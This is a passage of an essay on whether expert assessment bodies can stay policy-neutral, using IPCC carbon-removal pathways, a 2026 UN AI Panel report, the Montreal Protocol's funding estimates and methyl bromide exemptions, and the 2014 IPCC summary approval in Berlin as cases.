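Bioenergy with carbon capture is the best-known case of a modelling assumption that became an expected policy. Power stations would burn crops or wood, capture the carbon dioxide and store it underground. Since plants take carbon from the air as they grow, the process could in principle remove more carbon than it releases.

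Cost-minimising models include carbon dioxide removal partly because of discounting. Suppose that removing a tonne of carbon dioxide in 60 years will cost $200, while cutting a tonne of emissions now costs $60. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the future removal counts as about $11 today, so the cheapest pathway waits and removes the tonne later. At 1 per cent, it counts as about $110, so the cheapest pathway makes the cut now. The higher rate leaves the work to people who have not been born yet, and the pathway still meets its target in 2100.

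The pathways in the IPCC's 2014 report relied heavily on this technology, although nobody had shown that it could work at that scale. Researchers including Oliver Geden and Kevin Anderson accused modellers of telling politicians what they wanted to hear, that their targets were still within reach. Removing carbon with crops also needs land, and Hickel and Slameršak cite estimates of up to three times the area of India. The scenarios put most of the plantations in the global South. When Hickel and Slameršak compared scenarios with large and small amounts of carbon removal, they found that most of the extra energy went to the North. *Projecting a food insecure world* (2024) notes that all the pathways in the Sixth Assessment use land-based measures on a large scale, and that few researchers have studied who would bear the burden.

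After 2015, bioenergy with carbon capture increasingly appeared in national plans, and by 2021 it was in the scenarios of Britain's National Grid. Beck and Mahony (2018), in *The politics of anticipation*, suggest that pathways have a "world-making" power because they can help bring about the futures they describe. It is hard to say how much the models contributed. Governments that had promised to limit warming but kept emitting would have needed some way to remove carbon even without the models, though the models probably influenced which method they considered first.

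According to Resilience, an environmental website, modellers added options such as lower demand for energy and materials in response to objections from campaigners and other experts. By the Sixth Assessment, 34 per cent of the scenarios Scheifinger and colleagues classified relied mainly on lower demand, while 45 per cent relied on carbon removal.

### Maps and corridors

Ottmar Edenhofer, a German economist, co-chaired the IPCC group that produced the 2014 pathways. After governments cut parts of that report's summary, he and his colleague Jan Minx called for a clearer division of roles (PIK, *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*, 2014). They proposed that scientists act as mapmakers who chart routes to alternative goals, and policymakers as navigators who choose one. *Cartography of pathways* (Edenhofer and Kowarsch, 2015) developed this into a full model of assessment,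 a version of the "pragmatic-enlightened" approach to advice.

Under their model, authors describe several routes and how each would affect other things people care about, such as food, energy security and poverty. They also explain which values would lead someone to prefer one route over another. According to PIK's *A policy advice model for the IPCC assessments*, if a policy has severe side effects, governments should reconsider both the policy and the goal it serves. In the two-region table, authors using this model would include all three routes, list the effects on farmland and household bills beside the costs, and say that the first route appeals to people who care only about the total.

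Describing policy options without recommending one is hard. Authors have to understand values they may not share and compare side effects that have no common unit. They also need enough published research to work from. In a climate assessment, for example, three temperature goals, five ideas of justice and three strategies for cutting emissions make 45 routes, even with a single model and a single forecast of economic growth. Ministers won't read about 45 routes, so someone has to pick the few that go into the summary.

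Beck and Oomen (2021), in *Imagining the corridor of climate mitigation*, argue that the IPCC has narrowed the range of policy options as well as mapping them. By relying on integrated assessment models, it has limited the discussion to routes that look feasible within mainstream economics. It has given little attention, for example, to futures without continued economic growth in rich countries. The geographer Noel Castree and colleagues go further and want assessments that are openly political and present rival worldviews side by side.

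The goal can also narrow the discussion. *Making warming worlds* (Livingston, Thoni and Beck, 2024) examines a UN dialogue between experts and negotiators about the long-term temperature goal. It found that the focus on numerical targets pushed aside the question of who would gain or lose, and that participants had unequal chances to be heard. Experts who start from "2°C" when they map policy options have accepted the result of that discussion.

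Edenhofer can reply that these are complaints about a poor map, which can be fixed by adding routes. By his standard, it was right to include bioenergy in 2014, since governments needed to know the option existed, but wrong to show so few alternatives. This seems the best version of the fourth premise, but it makes neutrality depend on which routes researchers have had the money and interest to model. Authors who draw on a narrow literature can follow Edenhofer's approach faithfully and still steer governments toward particular options.

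Asking people earlier would help. Scheifinger and colleagues showed 24 volunteers simple graphs of different futures and asked which was fairest. The volunteers most often chose the one that reduced inequality, but they explained their choices mainly by saying that everyone should have enough or that there should be a limit. The sample is too small to represent the world, but the exercise suggests that modellers should ask for reasons as well as preferences, because the two can point to different scenarios.

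### Eight sentences from the UN Panel

The table classifies eight statements from the United Nations report of July 2026 to check whether the UN Panel kept its promise not to prescribe policy. A statement is a finding if evidence could settle it, a conditional finding if it gives the consequence of an action, and a recommendation if it states what governments need or praises one option. An API is a connection that lets developers use a model running on the company's computers.

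| What the Panel wrote | Kind of statement | Who would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning open models "can also degrade or remove safeguards against misuse" | Finding | Potential victims of misuse; sellers of closed models, if governments restrict open ones |
| Better access to computing power, regional development and work on more languages "would reduce dependency for lagging countries" | Conditional finding | Those countries; suppliers of chips and computing |
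| Banning minors from generative AI "would conflict with beneficial educational and healthcare AI applications" | Conditional finding | Children who benefit from AI; companies that sell it to schools |
| For local developers, "preferential API access and compute credits may further help" | Conditional finding, goal implied | Local developers; the companies whose models they use |
| Shared financing "may help" countries to pool resources, with the Secretary-General's proposed Global Fund on AI as the only example | Conditional in form, close to a recommendation | Countries that cannot afford to develop AI; whoever runs the fund |
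| A UN-based platform is "one promising option to host this dialogue" | Recommendation | States missing from current forums; the UN |
| "Legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems" | Recommendation | Users, especially vulnerable ones; firms that are already careful |
| "Agentic AI is a step change that demands action" | Recommendation to act, without saying how | People whom AI agents could harm; firms that sell testing and security |

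The second statement is the best of the eight. The Panel adds that these steps would weaken "the coercive power of withdrawing compute support, while opening new markets for suppliers". A reader learns what the policy would do and that both sides could benefit, but can still decide against it.

Preferential access for local developers also benefits the seller, which the Panel does not mention. A start-up in Nairobi that builds its product on discounted access may find it expensive to switch when the discount ends. Elsewhere in its report, the Panel warns about dependence on foreign models, and that warning should appear alongside this option.

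The sentence on the Global Fund names a single proposal and cites no evidence for it. The report omits who would pay, how large the fund would be and how it compares with other ways of raising the money. "May help" is cautious wording, but it leaves a minister with only one named fund to consider. The proposal also comes from the Secretary-General, who recommended the Panel's members to the General Assembly. That does not show favouritism, and the Assembly itself stressed capacity-building when it created the Panel, but a government that already distrusts the UN will notice the connection.

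The Panel compares options for the dialogue platform. It lists AI summits, standards bodies and industry groups, and calls each "thematic, partial and ad hoc". It gives no comparable drawbacks for a UN platform, such as slow negotiations or vetoes by governments that want to avoid scrutiny. A UN platform would probably give the 118 countries outside the main discussions a voice, while the hosts of the existing forums would lose some influence. Calling the platform "promising" is therefore a judgement about who should take part as well as what would work.

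The call for legal incentives is the clearest breach of the mandate. A search of the report for "should" finds other recommendations, including that governance "should not only target content moderation", but not this one, which uses "needed". The call also goes beyond the evidence, since the Panel admits in its list of gaps that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of governance instruments "remains thin". The Panel could easily have given ministers almost the same information in a conditional sentence: if governments want companies to prevent more harmful responses, legal duties could give companies a reason to do so, though few studies have tested how well such duties work.

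Havstad and Brown allow the IPCC to say that something needs to be done, as long as governments choose what to do, and "demands action" is closer to that. But anyone who uses the phrase still assumes that the risks of AI agents outweigh the drawbacks of acting early.

### Steering without recommendations

Bengio and colleagues' AI Safety Report does not recommend policies, and its advisory panel does not endorse any regulatory approach. However, about 50 pages of the 2026 edition cover ways of managing risk. About 27 of these cover risk management practices and technical safeguards, and another eight cover society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. No section is about competition law, taxes or a pause in development.

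A list like this can steer readers by making some measures more familiar than others. In his foreword to the report, India's minister Ashwini Vaishnaw writes that it "highlights practical approaches", and names model evaluations, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" safety commitments, in which a company promises stronger safeguards if its model reaches a certain capability. He seems to have taken a shortlist from the report, although it did not recommend one.

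AI companies can carry out all the measures on the shortlist while they continue to develop and sell their models. Bengio and colleagues report that most such efforts are voluntary, but that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of them into law. Complying with such a law will be cheaper for a company that helped invent the practice than for a newcomer. The emphasis on these measures has an innocent explanation, which is that researchers can only assess measures that someone has tried or at least studied, and companies have tried these. The IPCC was limited in the same way when it assessed low-energy futures.

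The UN Panel's recommendations are easier to argue with than the other report's list of safeguards. A government that dislikes the Global Fund can say so and ask for the evidence. It is harder to object to what a list leaves out. If the writers briefly described the measures they considered and left out, with their reasons, readers could challenge those omissions without the writers having to recommend anything.

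### The table of open and closed models

The choice between open and closed AI models has clear winners and losers, so it is a good test of whether assessors can describe a trade-off fairly. The UN Panel compares four types in a table. Developers of proprietary (closed) models keep the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) private, while open-weight developers publish them. Open-source developers also release some of what others need to reproduce the model, such as training data. In open development, the whole process is public.

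The Panel rates outsiders' control as none for closed models, medium for open-weight models and higher for the other two types. It rates the developer's ability to limit misuse as "maximum but currently insufficient" for closed models and "almost none" for the rest. The first of these ratings is even-handed, because closed developers can't cite it to claim that their models are safe. "Almost none" is too strong, since developers can test a model and remove dangerous material from its training data before they release it.

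The table's main weakness is its omissions. The Panel introduces it as an outline of trade-offs in access, transparency, reproducibility, security and control, but most of these have no separate row. Several of the missing facts appear elsewhere in the report, and the next table adds them for the two most common types.

| Question | Closed model | Open-weight model | In the Panel's table? |
|---|---|---|---|
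| How much control do outsiders have? | None | Medium | Yes |
| Can the developer limit misuse after release? | Yes, but not well enough | Hardly | Yes |
| Can the developer withdraw access? | Yes | No | No |
| Can users keep sensitive data in their own country? | Only if the supplier offers it | Yes | No |
| Can outsiders examine the model's internal workings? | Only if the developer lets them | Yes | No |

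A security official who reads only the Panel's table will see one advantage for each side and will probably give more weight to misuse. A health ministry in a poor country has more reason to care about the three added rows, because a foreign supplier could cut off a closed model that its clinics depend on. Neither table shows how much harm a given model could do, although an open model that can barely write a phishing email needs less caution than one that can attack a power grid. The Panel makes that distinction in its text, where it says the gap in safeguards matters most as open models reach dangerous capabilities. A row for capability would have shown both readers when the trade-off becomes serious.

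## How the ozone panels answer questions about who pays

Every three years, experts under the Montreal Protocol estimate how much money one group of countries needs from another. The governments that will pay and those that will receive the money both negotiate from this estimate. Neither of the AI bodies has yet had to produce one like it. If experts can make such an estimate without deciding who ought to pay, it is the best example supporting the case for separation.

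Governments set up the Multilateral Fund in 1990. Richer countries contribute to it, and it covers the extra costs that developing countries, known as Article 5 parties, face when they give up chemicals under the treaty. Article 5 parties also have later deadlines for doing so.

### The technology panel's rules

The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel has about 20 members, and more than 150 volunteers serve on it and its five committees. Under its terms of reference, which appear in the Ozone Secretariat's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*, the panel "does not evaluate policy issues and does not recommend policy", and it may not judge the merit of national plans. It can make recommendations only when governments specifically ask for them. In July 2026, for example, one of its committees suggested that governments consider approving a method of destroying old refrigerants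 with steam plasma, and in November they did.

About half the members should come from Article 5 parties. Governments nominate and appoint them for up to four years, but members cannot be current government representatives and may not take instructions from anyone. Many work in industry, because the people who know how to build a refrigerator without a given chemical tend to work for refrigerator manufacturers, which can gain or lose a great deal from what the panel writes.

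The panel handles questions about who pays mainly through disclosure. Every year, members must declare any shares, patents, jobs and consultancies that bear on the work, and who pays for them to take part. A member may withhold a trade secret, but must then stay out of all discussions and decisions on that topic. Strong opinions do not count as a conflict of interest, and the panel is supposed to balance them. It writes its reports by consensus but must also reflect minority views, so a dissenting expert's view should appear in the text even if that expert comes from a small country.

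These rules have weak spots. If a dispute over a panel member's conflict of interest cannot be settled informally, excluding that person requires the votes of three quarters of the other members. On a panel of 20, five colleagues could block the exclusion. The panel also works only in English and does not admit observers.

The panel does not always keep to its mandate either. In July 2026 it discussed PFAS, a large family of long-lasting fluorinated chemicals that includes some substitutes for ozone-depleting substances. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), the panel called for jurisdictions to align their PFAS regulations more closely. When the EU asked about this, the panel said it was always "policy neutral". It had good reason to raise the subject, because airlines will not commit to a new fire suppressant that regulators may soon restrict.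 But it could have reported the delay without advising regulators how to respond, and manufacturers of fluorinated chemicals would probably welcome its advice.

### The 2026 funding estimate

In November 2025, governments asked the panel to help them decide the "appropriate level" of the Fund for 2027–2029. "Appropriate" is vague, but they made the question one the panel could answer by calculation, instructing it to estimate what it would cost Article 5 parties to meet deadlines they had already accepted.

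HCFCs damage the ozone layer, and developing countries must cut them by 97.5 per cent by 2030. HFCs replaced many ozone-depleting chemicals in refrigerators and air conditioners. They don't damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments added them to the treaty in the Kigali Amendment of 2016. Most developing countries must cut HFCs to 10 per cent below an agreed baseline by 2029. Ten others, including India, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, only have to freeze them by 2028.

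The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel published the estimate in May 2026 in its *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund*. The figures are in millions of dollars.

| Item | Low end | High end | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCFCs | 451 | 573 | Cost per kilogram |
| HFCs | 702 | 1,053 | Timing of payments; extra help for small firms |
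| Standing costs, such as national ozone offices | 129 | 129 | None |
| Total | 1,282 | 1,755 | |

The Fund's budget for 2024–2026 was $965 million, so even the low end was about a third higher. Both figures are totals, and money left over from earlier years can cover part of them, so they don't show how much rich countries must contribute. Of the $965 million, only $526 million came from new contributions.

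The HCFC range depends on how much the Fund pays for each kilogram of a chemical that a factory gives up. The Fund's guidelines set ceilings, but past projects have cost less on average. The panel got $573 million by using the ceilings and $451 million by using past averages. It calculated the lower figure because governments had told it to use historical experience as well as the ceilings. That instruction favoured the countries that pay into the Fund, but it was also sensible, and it is printed in the report.

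For HFCs, the panel had too few past projects to calculate an average, so it used the guidelines. It then made a second estimate that gave smaller firms the higher rates the guidelines allow them, which added about $80 million. The panel also divided its nine-year cost estimate between three budgets in two ways, and this difference in timing had a much larger effect.

| Period | Schedule A | Schedule B |
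|---|---|---|
| 2027–2029 | 970–1,053 | 702–781 |
| 2030–2032 | 877–908 | 1,050–1,085 |
| 2033–2035 | 487–503 | 583–600 |
| Nine years | 2,334–2,464 | 2,335–2,466 |

The two schedules cost almost the same in total, but Schedule B defers about $270 million beyond the next three years. More than half of the gap between $1,282 million and $1,755 million therefore comes from the timing of payments rather than the cost of the work. If the deferred payments are made three or six years later, a donor that discounts at 5 per cent a year saves the equivalent of about $48 million today. A factory owner in Lagos may have to wait for the money even though the 2029 deadline does not change. The panel offered both schedules and left the choice to governments, as a neutral adviser should.

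Other judgements are harder to see in the totals. The Fund does not pay for the foreign-owned share of some factories, so the panel took 15 per cent off its estimates for manufacturing, which lowers the bill for donors. When governments asked about the deduction in July, the panel called the figure a reasonable "legacy assumption". The panel also left out the cost of the offices that manage projects. It said that reversing both choices could raise the total by around 15 per cent, which would take the high end past $2 billion.

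On these two points, the task force made choices that lowered its estimate, and it said so. Twelve of its 18 members came from developing countries, which receive the money, so a donor might have expected them to inflate the figure. Their choices don't prove that they were unbiased throughout, but they count against the idea that experts simply favor their own countries.

The most contested judgement was which starting point to use for the cuts. Suppose a country has a baseline of 1,000 tonnes of HFCs and now uses 850. The treaty requires a 10 per cent cut from the baseline, which allows the country 900 tonnes. The Fund should pay for a cut of 100 tonnes if the starting point is the baseline, but for nothing if it is actual use, because the country is already below its limit. However, the country's use may be about to rise quickly if few of its people own air conditioners yet.

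The panel measured from the baseline and said its instructions required this. For HFC factories in China and India, though, it set aside money for planning but none for investment, because both countries were already producing well below their limits. Donors could fairly ask why the same reasoning did not apply to countries that use less than they are allowed.

Countries that use very little of these chemicals had a separate complaint. A small island needs a licensing system and trained technicians even if it imports hardly any refrigerant. If those cost $200,000, they come to $20 a kilogram for a country that uses 10 tonnes, but 20 cents a kilogram for one that uses 1,000 tonnes. A formula that pays by the kilogram therefore suits large users. The panel devoted a chapter to these countries' needs but left the extra costs described there out of its total.

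### What governments did with the estimate

At the July meeting in Bangkok, most speakers' views matched their countries' position as contributors to the Fund or recipients of its money. Canada, Japan, the EU and the United States wanted an estimate based on actual consumption, and the United States complained that the panel was costing "maximalist" scenarios. China, Indonesia, Türkiye and Lebanon wanted the Fund to match the needs the panel had identified. But almost all of the argument was about tonnages, prices and dates, and nobody had to reopen the question of whether rich countries should pay at all.

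After the two groups had consulted separately, governments asked the panel for more work. They wanted it to test other assumptions about baselines and timetables, use cost data from the past six years, and add high-end estimates for countries with low consumption and for managing used refrigerants. These requests served both sides, since the historical costs were likely to lower the figure and the high-end estimates to raise it.

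According to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), the panel's revised range was $1,230 million to $1,692 million. Donors had pressed hard for a much lower number, but both ends of the range had fallen by only about 4 per cent.

Governments instead negotiated a total of $695 million at a meeting in Kigali in November, the Ozone Secretariat reported. Of this, $360 million is new contributions, almost a third less than in the previous three years, and $335 million is money carried over. The total is a little over half of the low end of the panel's revised estimate.

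The Secretariat described the sum as "adequate". Many delegates said it did not reflect real needs, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). The leftover money, which equals about a third of the previous budget, gives the donors' side some support. New Zealand had complained in July that overestimates leave large sums unspent. But slow approvals could also leave money unspent, even where the need is real.

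A defender of separation can be fairly happy with this episode. The experts estimated the cost and governments decided what to pay, so anyone can see that the $535 million gap was the governments' decision. If governments had announced $695 million without an expert estimate, poorer countries would have had much less to support their case.

Still, the estimate answers only part of the question governments faced, because it starts with deadlines and works out the money needed to meet them. Ministers who knew they would agree on much less also needed to know what the smaller sum would buy, and which countries would then miss their targets or have to pay for themselves. The panel could report what would happen with, say, $700 million or $1 billion. This would make it harder for donors to cut the budget without noticing which countries would be worse off.

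### The science panel's tables of options

The Protocol's Scientific Assessment Panel has an easier task. It reports every four years, and has published tables showing how further controls would affect the ozone layer. Each row pairs a group of chemicals with an action governments could take, such as stopping production or destroying the stock that remains in old equipment. The columns show how much the action would reduce ozone-depleting chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere, and when they would return to their 1980 level.

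The main measure adds up the excess over the 1980 level, year by year, until it disappears. Suppose the excess is 100 units today and falls steadily to zero over 40 years. The sum is half of 100 times 40, or 2,000 unit-years. An action that lowers the excess by 5 units for the first 20 years removes 100 unit-years, or 5 per cent. One that lowers it by 2.5 units throughout also removes about 5 per cent, but only this second action brings the ozone layer back to its 1980 level sooner, by a year.

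People alive now would gain more from the first action, since it prevents more ultraviolet exposure over the next two decades. A government that wants to announce an early recovery would prefer the second. The panel has stayed out of this choice by printing both columns.

These findings are almost purely conditional. The scientists leave the questions of whether an action is affordable and who would pay for it to the technology panel and governments. They can also cover their options more fully than the mapmakers Edenhofer wanted for climate policy, who have to leave out most of the possible routes. There are few enough important ozone-depleting chemicals that the scientists can give almost every one a row in the table.

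The 1980 benchmark is a convention, and adding up unit-years treats a year in the 2050s the same as next year. Both choices involve judgement, but neither clearly favours one country over another, so they are much less contentious than the value of a life or the price of a tonne of carbon.

### Methyl bromide

Exemptions for methyl bromide were a much harder test. Farmers pumped this ozone-destroying gas into soil to kill weeds, worms and fungi before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. Developed countries had to stop most uses by 2005, but could ask for exemptions for "critical" ones. The panel's methyl bromide committee then had to advise how much each country could keep using.

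A use counts as critical if losing methyl bromide would cause "a significant market disruption" and users have no technically and economically feasible alternative. The government that wants the exemption makes this judgement first and submits its request in January. The committee publishes initial recommendations around May, and the government can respond before the committee makes its final recommendations. All the parties then decide at the end of the year.

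Suppose a government asks for 250 tonnes to treat 1,000 hectares at 250 kilograms per hectare. The committee might find that 200 kilograms is enough if farmers cover the soil with better plastic film, and that they could treat a fifth of the land another way. It would then recommend 160 tonnes. The dose is a technical question that agronomists can answer by running trials.

Trial data alone can't show the committee whether an alternative to methyl bromide is economically feasible, because they don't establish whose losses should count. If a grower spends $88 to produce $100 worth of strawberries, an alternative that costs the same but cuts the harvest by 10 per cent reduces sales to $90 and profit from $12 to $2. A shopper may notice only a slightly higher price. A grower in another country who has already given up methyl bromide might also object to competing with one who is allowed to keep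 using it.

At a special meeting in March 2004, governments granted 11 countries about 13,400 tonnes for the following year. The United States got roughly 8,900 tonnes of this, or 35 per cent of what it used in 1991. Much of the American case rested on crops such as Californian strawberries.

In *From Precaution to Profit* (2013), the sociologist Brian Gareau criticised these exemptions, arguing that concern for particular growers' markets had displaced the precaution behind the earlier controls on CFCs, and that disputes over technical evidence helped powerful governments protect their industries. His criticism is strongest against the exemption criteria. Once governments had written "market disruption" into the test, even a scrupulous committee had to give weight to growers' profits, and the test has no similar criterion for people who get skin cancer from thinner ozone.

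The committee's defenders can answer that governments wrote the criteria and made the final decisions. The process also forced growers to justify their requests in public and to apply again each year. The American exemption shrank to about 235 tonnes in 2016, the last year the United States received one, which was less than 3 per cent of the amount granted in 2004. It is hard to know whether a flat ban would have worked faster or led the United States to ignore the treaty on this point.

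Both sides could cite the uses of methyl bromide that never needed these exemptions. The treaty does not limit its use for quarantine, when exporters fumigate goods to keep pests from crossing borders. In 2026, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the committee warned that atmospheric levels had stopped falling because these uses continue, although effective and safer alternatives exist. India and Pakistan have increased their consumption considerably, while China and New Zealand have cut theirs sharply. The committee can report this but has no limit to apply, whereas the annual review that Gareau criticised had at least reduced the uses it covered.

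I still count methyl bromide as a failure of strict separation. The experts recommended how much of it a named country could use, under a test that required them to weigh its farmers' losses. Governments had asked for these recommendations, so the experts broke no rule against unrequested advice. But the recommendations affected who could stay in business, and a different reading of "economically feasible" would have changed who benefited.

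### Which conditions hold for AI

The panels have worked well mainly because governments had already settled the most divisive questions, deciding in the treaty and its amendments which chemicals to give up and by when. The technology panel therefore never has to say how much ozone loss is tolerable. Where governments have not agreed to give up a chemical, even requests for information about it can stall. In July 2026 Lesotho asked for further assessment of nitrous oxide, which damages ozone but is not controlled under the treaty, and then withdrew its proposal.

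Governments have not agreed on a goal of this kind for AI. They have not decided what chance of a catastrophe is acceptable, or how much misuse society should tolerate in exchange for open models. California's law and OpenAI's framework do set thresholds, but they differ greatly and neither binds other countries. Experts could estimate the cost of complying with California's law much as the technology panel estimates the cost of phasing out HCFCs. They would have to choose a target themselves before they could make a similar estimate for the whole world.

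Governments had also settled who pays for the ozone phase-out. They divide contributions to the Fund according to the scale they use for the UN budget, and no country pays more than 22 per cent. The most any country could pay towards the $360 million agreed in November is therefore about $79 million over three years. For AI, there is only the Secretary-General's proposal for a global fund, with no rule for dividing the cost. AI does not meet this condition either, but it may be the easiest one to change. Governments could agree to share the cost of safety tests in languages such as Tigrinya without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. A panel could then calculate the total. For example, if testing a model in one language costs $400,000, testing it in 50 would cost $20 million.

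The Montreal Protocol's rules about extra time would be much harder to copy for AI. The treaty gave later deadlines to developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person. A similar rule for AI might count computing power per person. By the UN Panel's figures for large AI clusters in 2025, the United States had five times as much computing power as China, and about 20 times as much per person. Such a rule could therefore give China extra time, as the Montreal Protocol does. The United States seems unlikely to agree to this.

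Delay also carries a different risk with AI than with ozone-depleting gases. Those gases do their damage gradually, and a small country that phases them out ten years late adds little to the total. An AI model that can help someone attack a power grid might do serious harm in its first week, wherever its developer is based. Extra time makes more sense for duties such as annual reporting, where a late start puts fewer people in danger.

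The ozone panels also had substitutes to assess. A company that gives up one refrigerant can usually sell refrigerators that use another, and some companies profit from the change. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) records that almost all parties have met their first HFC targets, and that world HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023. With decent substitutes available, governments argue over the cost of switching, which experts can help with.

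The ozone panels have had less success where a chemical has no substitute. Aircraft still rely on the gas halon 1301 to put out fires in engines and cargo holds. The technology panel's fire committee expects supplies to run out in 2035, give or take four years, but aircraft designs now in production will need the gas for at least 50 years. A better estimate of costs won't solve this, and governments are unlikely to ban the gas while planes depend on it.

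For some purposes, a risky AI system has a safer substitute. A clinic can replace a chatbot that gives unsafe answers with one that has done better in tests. In other cases the useful ability and the dangerous one are the same. A model that finds software flaws helps a bank repair its systems and a criminal break into them. If governments want to restrict such a model but allow exceptions, they may ask experts which banks, laboratories or countries need it. Those experts would have much the same job as the methyl bromide committee, but without an agreed phase-out date.

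## Who controls the wording

Governments that dislike an estimate from the ozone panels can ask for more work or agree on a smaller sum, but they don't edit the estimate. Governments must approve the IPCC's summary sentence by sentence. The fifth premise in the argument for separation, that assessment bodies can keep interested parties from controlling the wording, is therefore hardest to defend in the IPCC's case.

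### How governments approve a summary

The main report of an IPCC working group can run to 2,000 pages, and governments accept it as a whole without rewriting it. They go through the Summary for Policymakers, which is about 30 pages long, line by line. *A philosopher at the IPCC* (Broome, 2014) describes the procedure from the authors' side. Each sentence of the draft appears on a screen, delegates propose changes, and the authors say whether the main report supports them. Once nobody objects to the sentence, the chair approves it with a gavel.

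A sentence therefore needs support in the main report and the consent of every delegation in the room. The IPCC's defenders are right that no single government controls what goes in, and authors can block false additions, but one determined government can keep a true sentence out. If each of 107 delegations had a 1 per cent chance of holding out against a given sentence, and they decided independently, only about a third of sentences would survive. Delegations usually give way, so the real losses are much smaller. If a delegation is still objecting when time runs out, the sentence is dropped, which suits anyone who didn't want the point made.

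### Berlin, April 2014

Delegates from 107 countries met in Berlin to approve the summary of the IPCC's report on cutting emissions. Their governments were already negotiating the agreement they hoped to reach in Paris the next year, and they might cite the summary against one another there.

The draft divided countries into four income groups taken from the World Bank. Its figures showed that emissions from the upper-middle-income group had risen sharply in the decade to 2010. *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics* (Pidcock 2014) explained that emissions from industrialised countries had begun to level off, although these countries had contributed most since the industrial revolution. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, compared a leaked draft with the approved summary and counted the income groups among the most conspicuous cuts. The table draws on the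 day-by-day record in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *12th Session of the IPCC Working Group III* (2014).

| In the draft | In the approved summary |
|---|---|
| Figure of carbon dioxide emissions by region | Deleted |
| Figure of greenhouse gas emissions by income group | Deleted |
| Figure of trends in those emissions by income group | Deleted |
| Figure of fossil-fuel emissions by income group, counted both where people burn the fuel and where they consume the goods | Deleted |
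| Two paragraphs on growth in emissions, and emissions per person, by region and income group | Deleted |
| Growth in emissions by economic sector | Kept, without the second half of the paragraph |
| Economic and population growth as the main drivers of carbon dioxide emissions worldwide | Kept |

The last row matters most for the question of who benefits. The approved IPCC summary states that the contribution of economic growth to emissions "has risen sharply", but not in which countries. Governments accepted the global finding and removed the parts that broke it down among countries.

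In an interview for *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies* (Howard, 2014), David Victor, an author of the report, named Brazil, China, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia among the objectors. They said that the World Bank's categories had no place in climate policy and that income did not "capture history". They also worried that the figures would draw attention away from rich countries' accumulated emissions, and so weaken the objectors' position in Paris. The report's authors replied that income explained emissions better than any other indicator they had assessed, and that dividing the world into developed and developing countries would hide the poorest ones, whose emissions were still low.

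One of the objections had technical merit. Some delegates said that grouping countries by their income at a single date, as the figure did, would bias the results. Suppose two equally poor countries each emit 1 billion tonnes in 2000. By 2010 one has industrialised, moved into the upper-middle-income group and doubled its emissions, while the other is still poor and emits 1.1 billion tonnes. If countries are grouped by their income in 2010, emissions rose by 100 per cent in the upper-middle group and by 10 per cent in the poorer group. If they are grouped by their income in 2000, both countries are in the same group, and its emissions rose by 55 per cent. Both calculations are correct, but the first makes rapid growth look like a characteristic of upper-middle-income countries, when rapid growth is how the country entered that group. A note under the figure could have explained this.

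The objectors told the IPCC to stick to science and leave politics alone, while their opponents said they were being true to the scientific literature. After three days without agreement, Ottmar Edenhofer, one of the group's co-chairs, proposed deleting the figures, and the delegates agreed. Saint Lucia, Madagascar and Mexico were among the countries that regretted the deletion, so the split was not simply between rich and poor.

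Rich countries blocked comparisons too. China asked to restore a sentence from an earlier draft, according to which the emissions embodied in infrastructure were over five times as high per person in industrialised countries as in developing ones. The United States, Britain and the Netherlands opposed the request, and the sentence stayed out.

The authors then asked to keep at least the references to the chapters containing the deleted material. Saudi Arabia, China, India and others refused. The Netherlands suggested a footnote recording its objection to the deletion. Delegates tried to find a compromise but failed, and the references were removed. Broome writes that the summary lost every reference to parts of the report that mentioned income groups. That is slightly too strong, because the approved text still cites both disputed chapter sections to support its paragraph on economic and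 population growth.

Governments could not change the chapters or the longer Technical Summary, and the figures remain in both. The IPCC (2015) published the Technical Summary in the same volume as the approved summary. Anyone who knew that something was missing could find it, though few ministers would have looked.

### The passages on ethics

The passages on ethics, which Broome had helped to write, fared better than the material on income groups. Delegates could not agree on them in the full meeting, so a smaller group of authors and governments spent three and a half days on one page of text, which grew to three pages. Developing countries wanted the text to mention a right to development, and developed countries resisted. On the Wednesday evening, delegates gave the authors two versions and told them which side would reject each.

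One delegate privately warned the authors that his delegation was close to deleting the whole section. The authors replied that if that happened, they would no longer be the summary's authors and could say what they liked to the press. The deletion would also embarrass whoever insisted on it, since the IPCC had emphasized that it was bringing ethics into its report. The delegates calmed down, and the full meeting passed the section in a few minutes at 1.20 on Friday morning.

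The approved section acknowledges that many areas of climate policy involve value judgements, and that countries differ in their past and future contributions to greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. It also covers the equity weights that economists had left out in 1995. According to the IPCC summary, ethical theories based on social welfare imply that analysts should apply these weights to monetary benefits and harms. Governments that had once vetoed a chapter summary over the monetary value it put on a life accepted this conditional finding on a deeply divisive subject.

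Governments were less willing to say what followed for particular countries. The authors had removed a paragraph on sharing the effort equitably before the session began, and governments added a footnote to say that calling the climate a "global commons problem" had no implications for how to share the effort. Brazil proposed a sentence from the IPCC's physical science report, that choosing a measure for comparing gases involves value judgements. It got only a statement that all such measures have limitations. The choice of measure can decide which of two countries looks like the bigger polluter, as the methane example showed. Broome concluded that delegates had "mauled" the passages on ethics but had not left them entirely empty.

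### What the authors made of it

Broome objected unequivocally to the deletion of the figures. He wrote that nobody had found a scientific error in them and that governments had "censored" them for political reasons only. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had led work on the section about international cooperation, raised a similar complaint with the co-chairs in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014). He said that governments would approve the section only after removing almost 75 per cent of the text. He later told the Rainforest Journalism Fund that he gave in because refusing would have brought down the whole summary.

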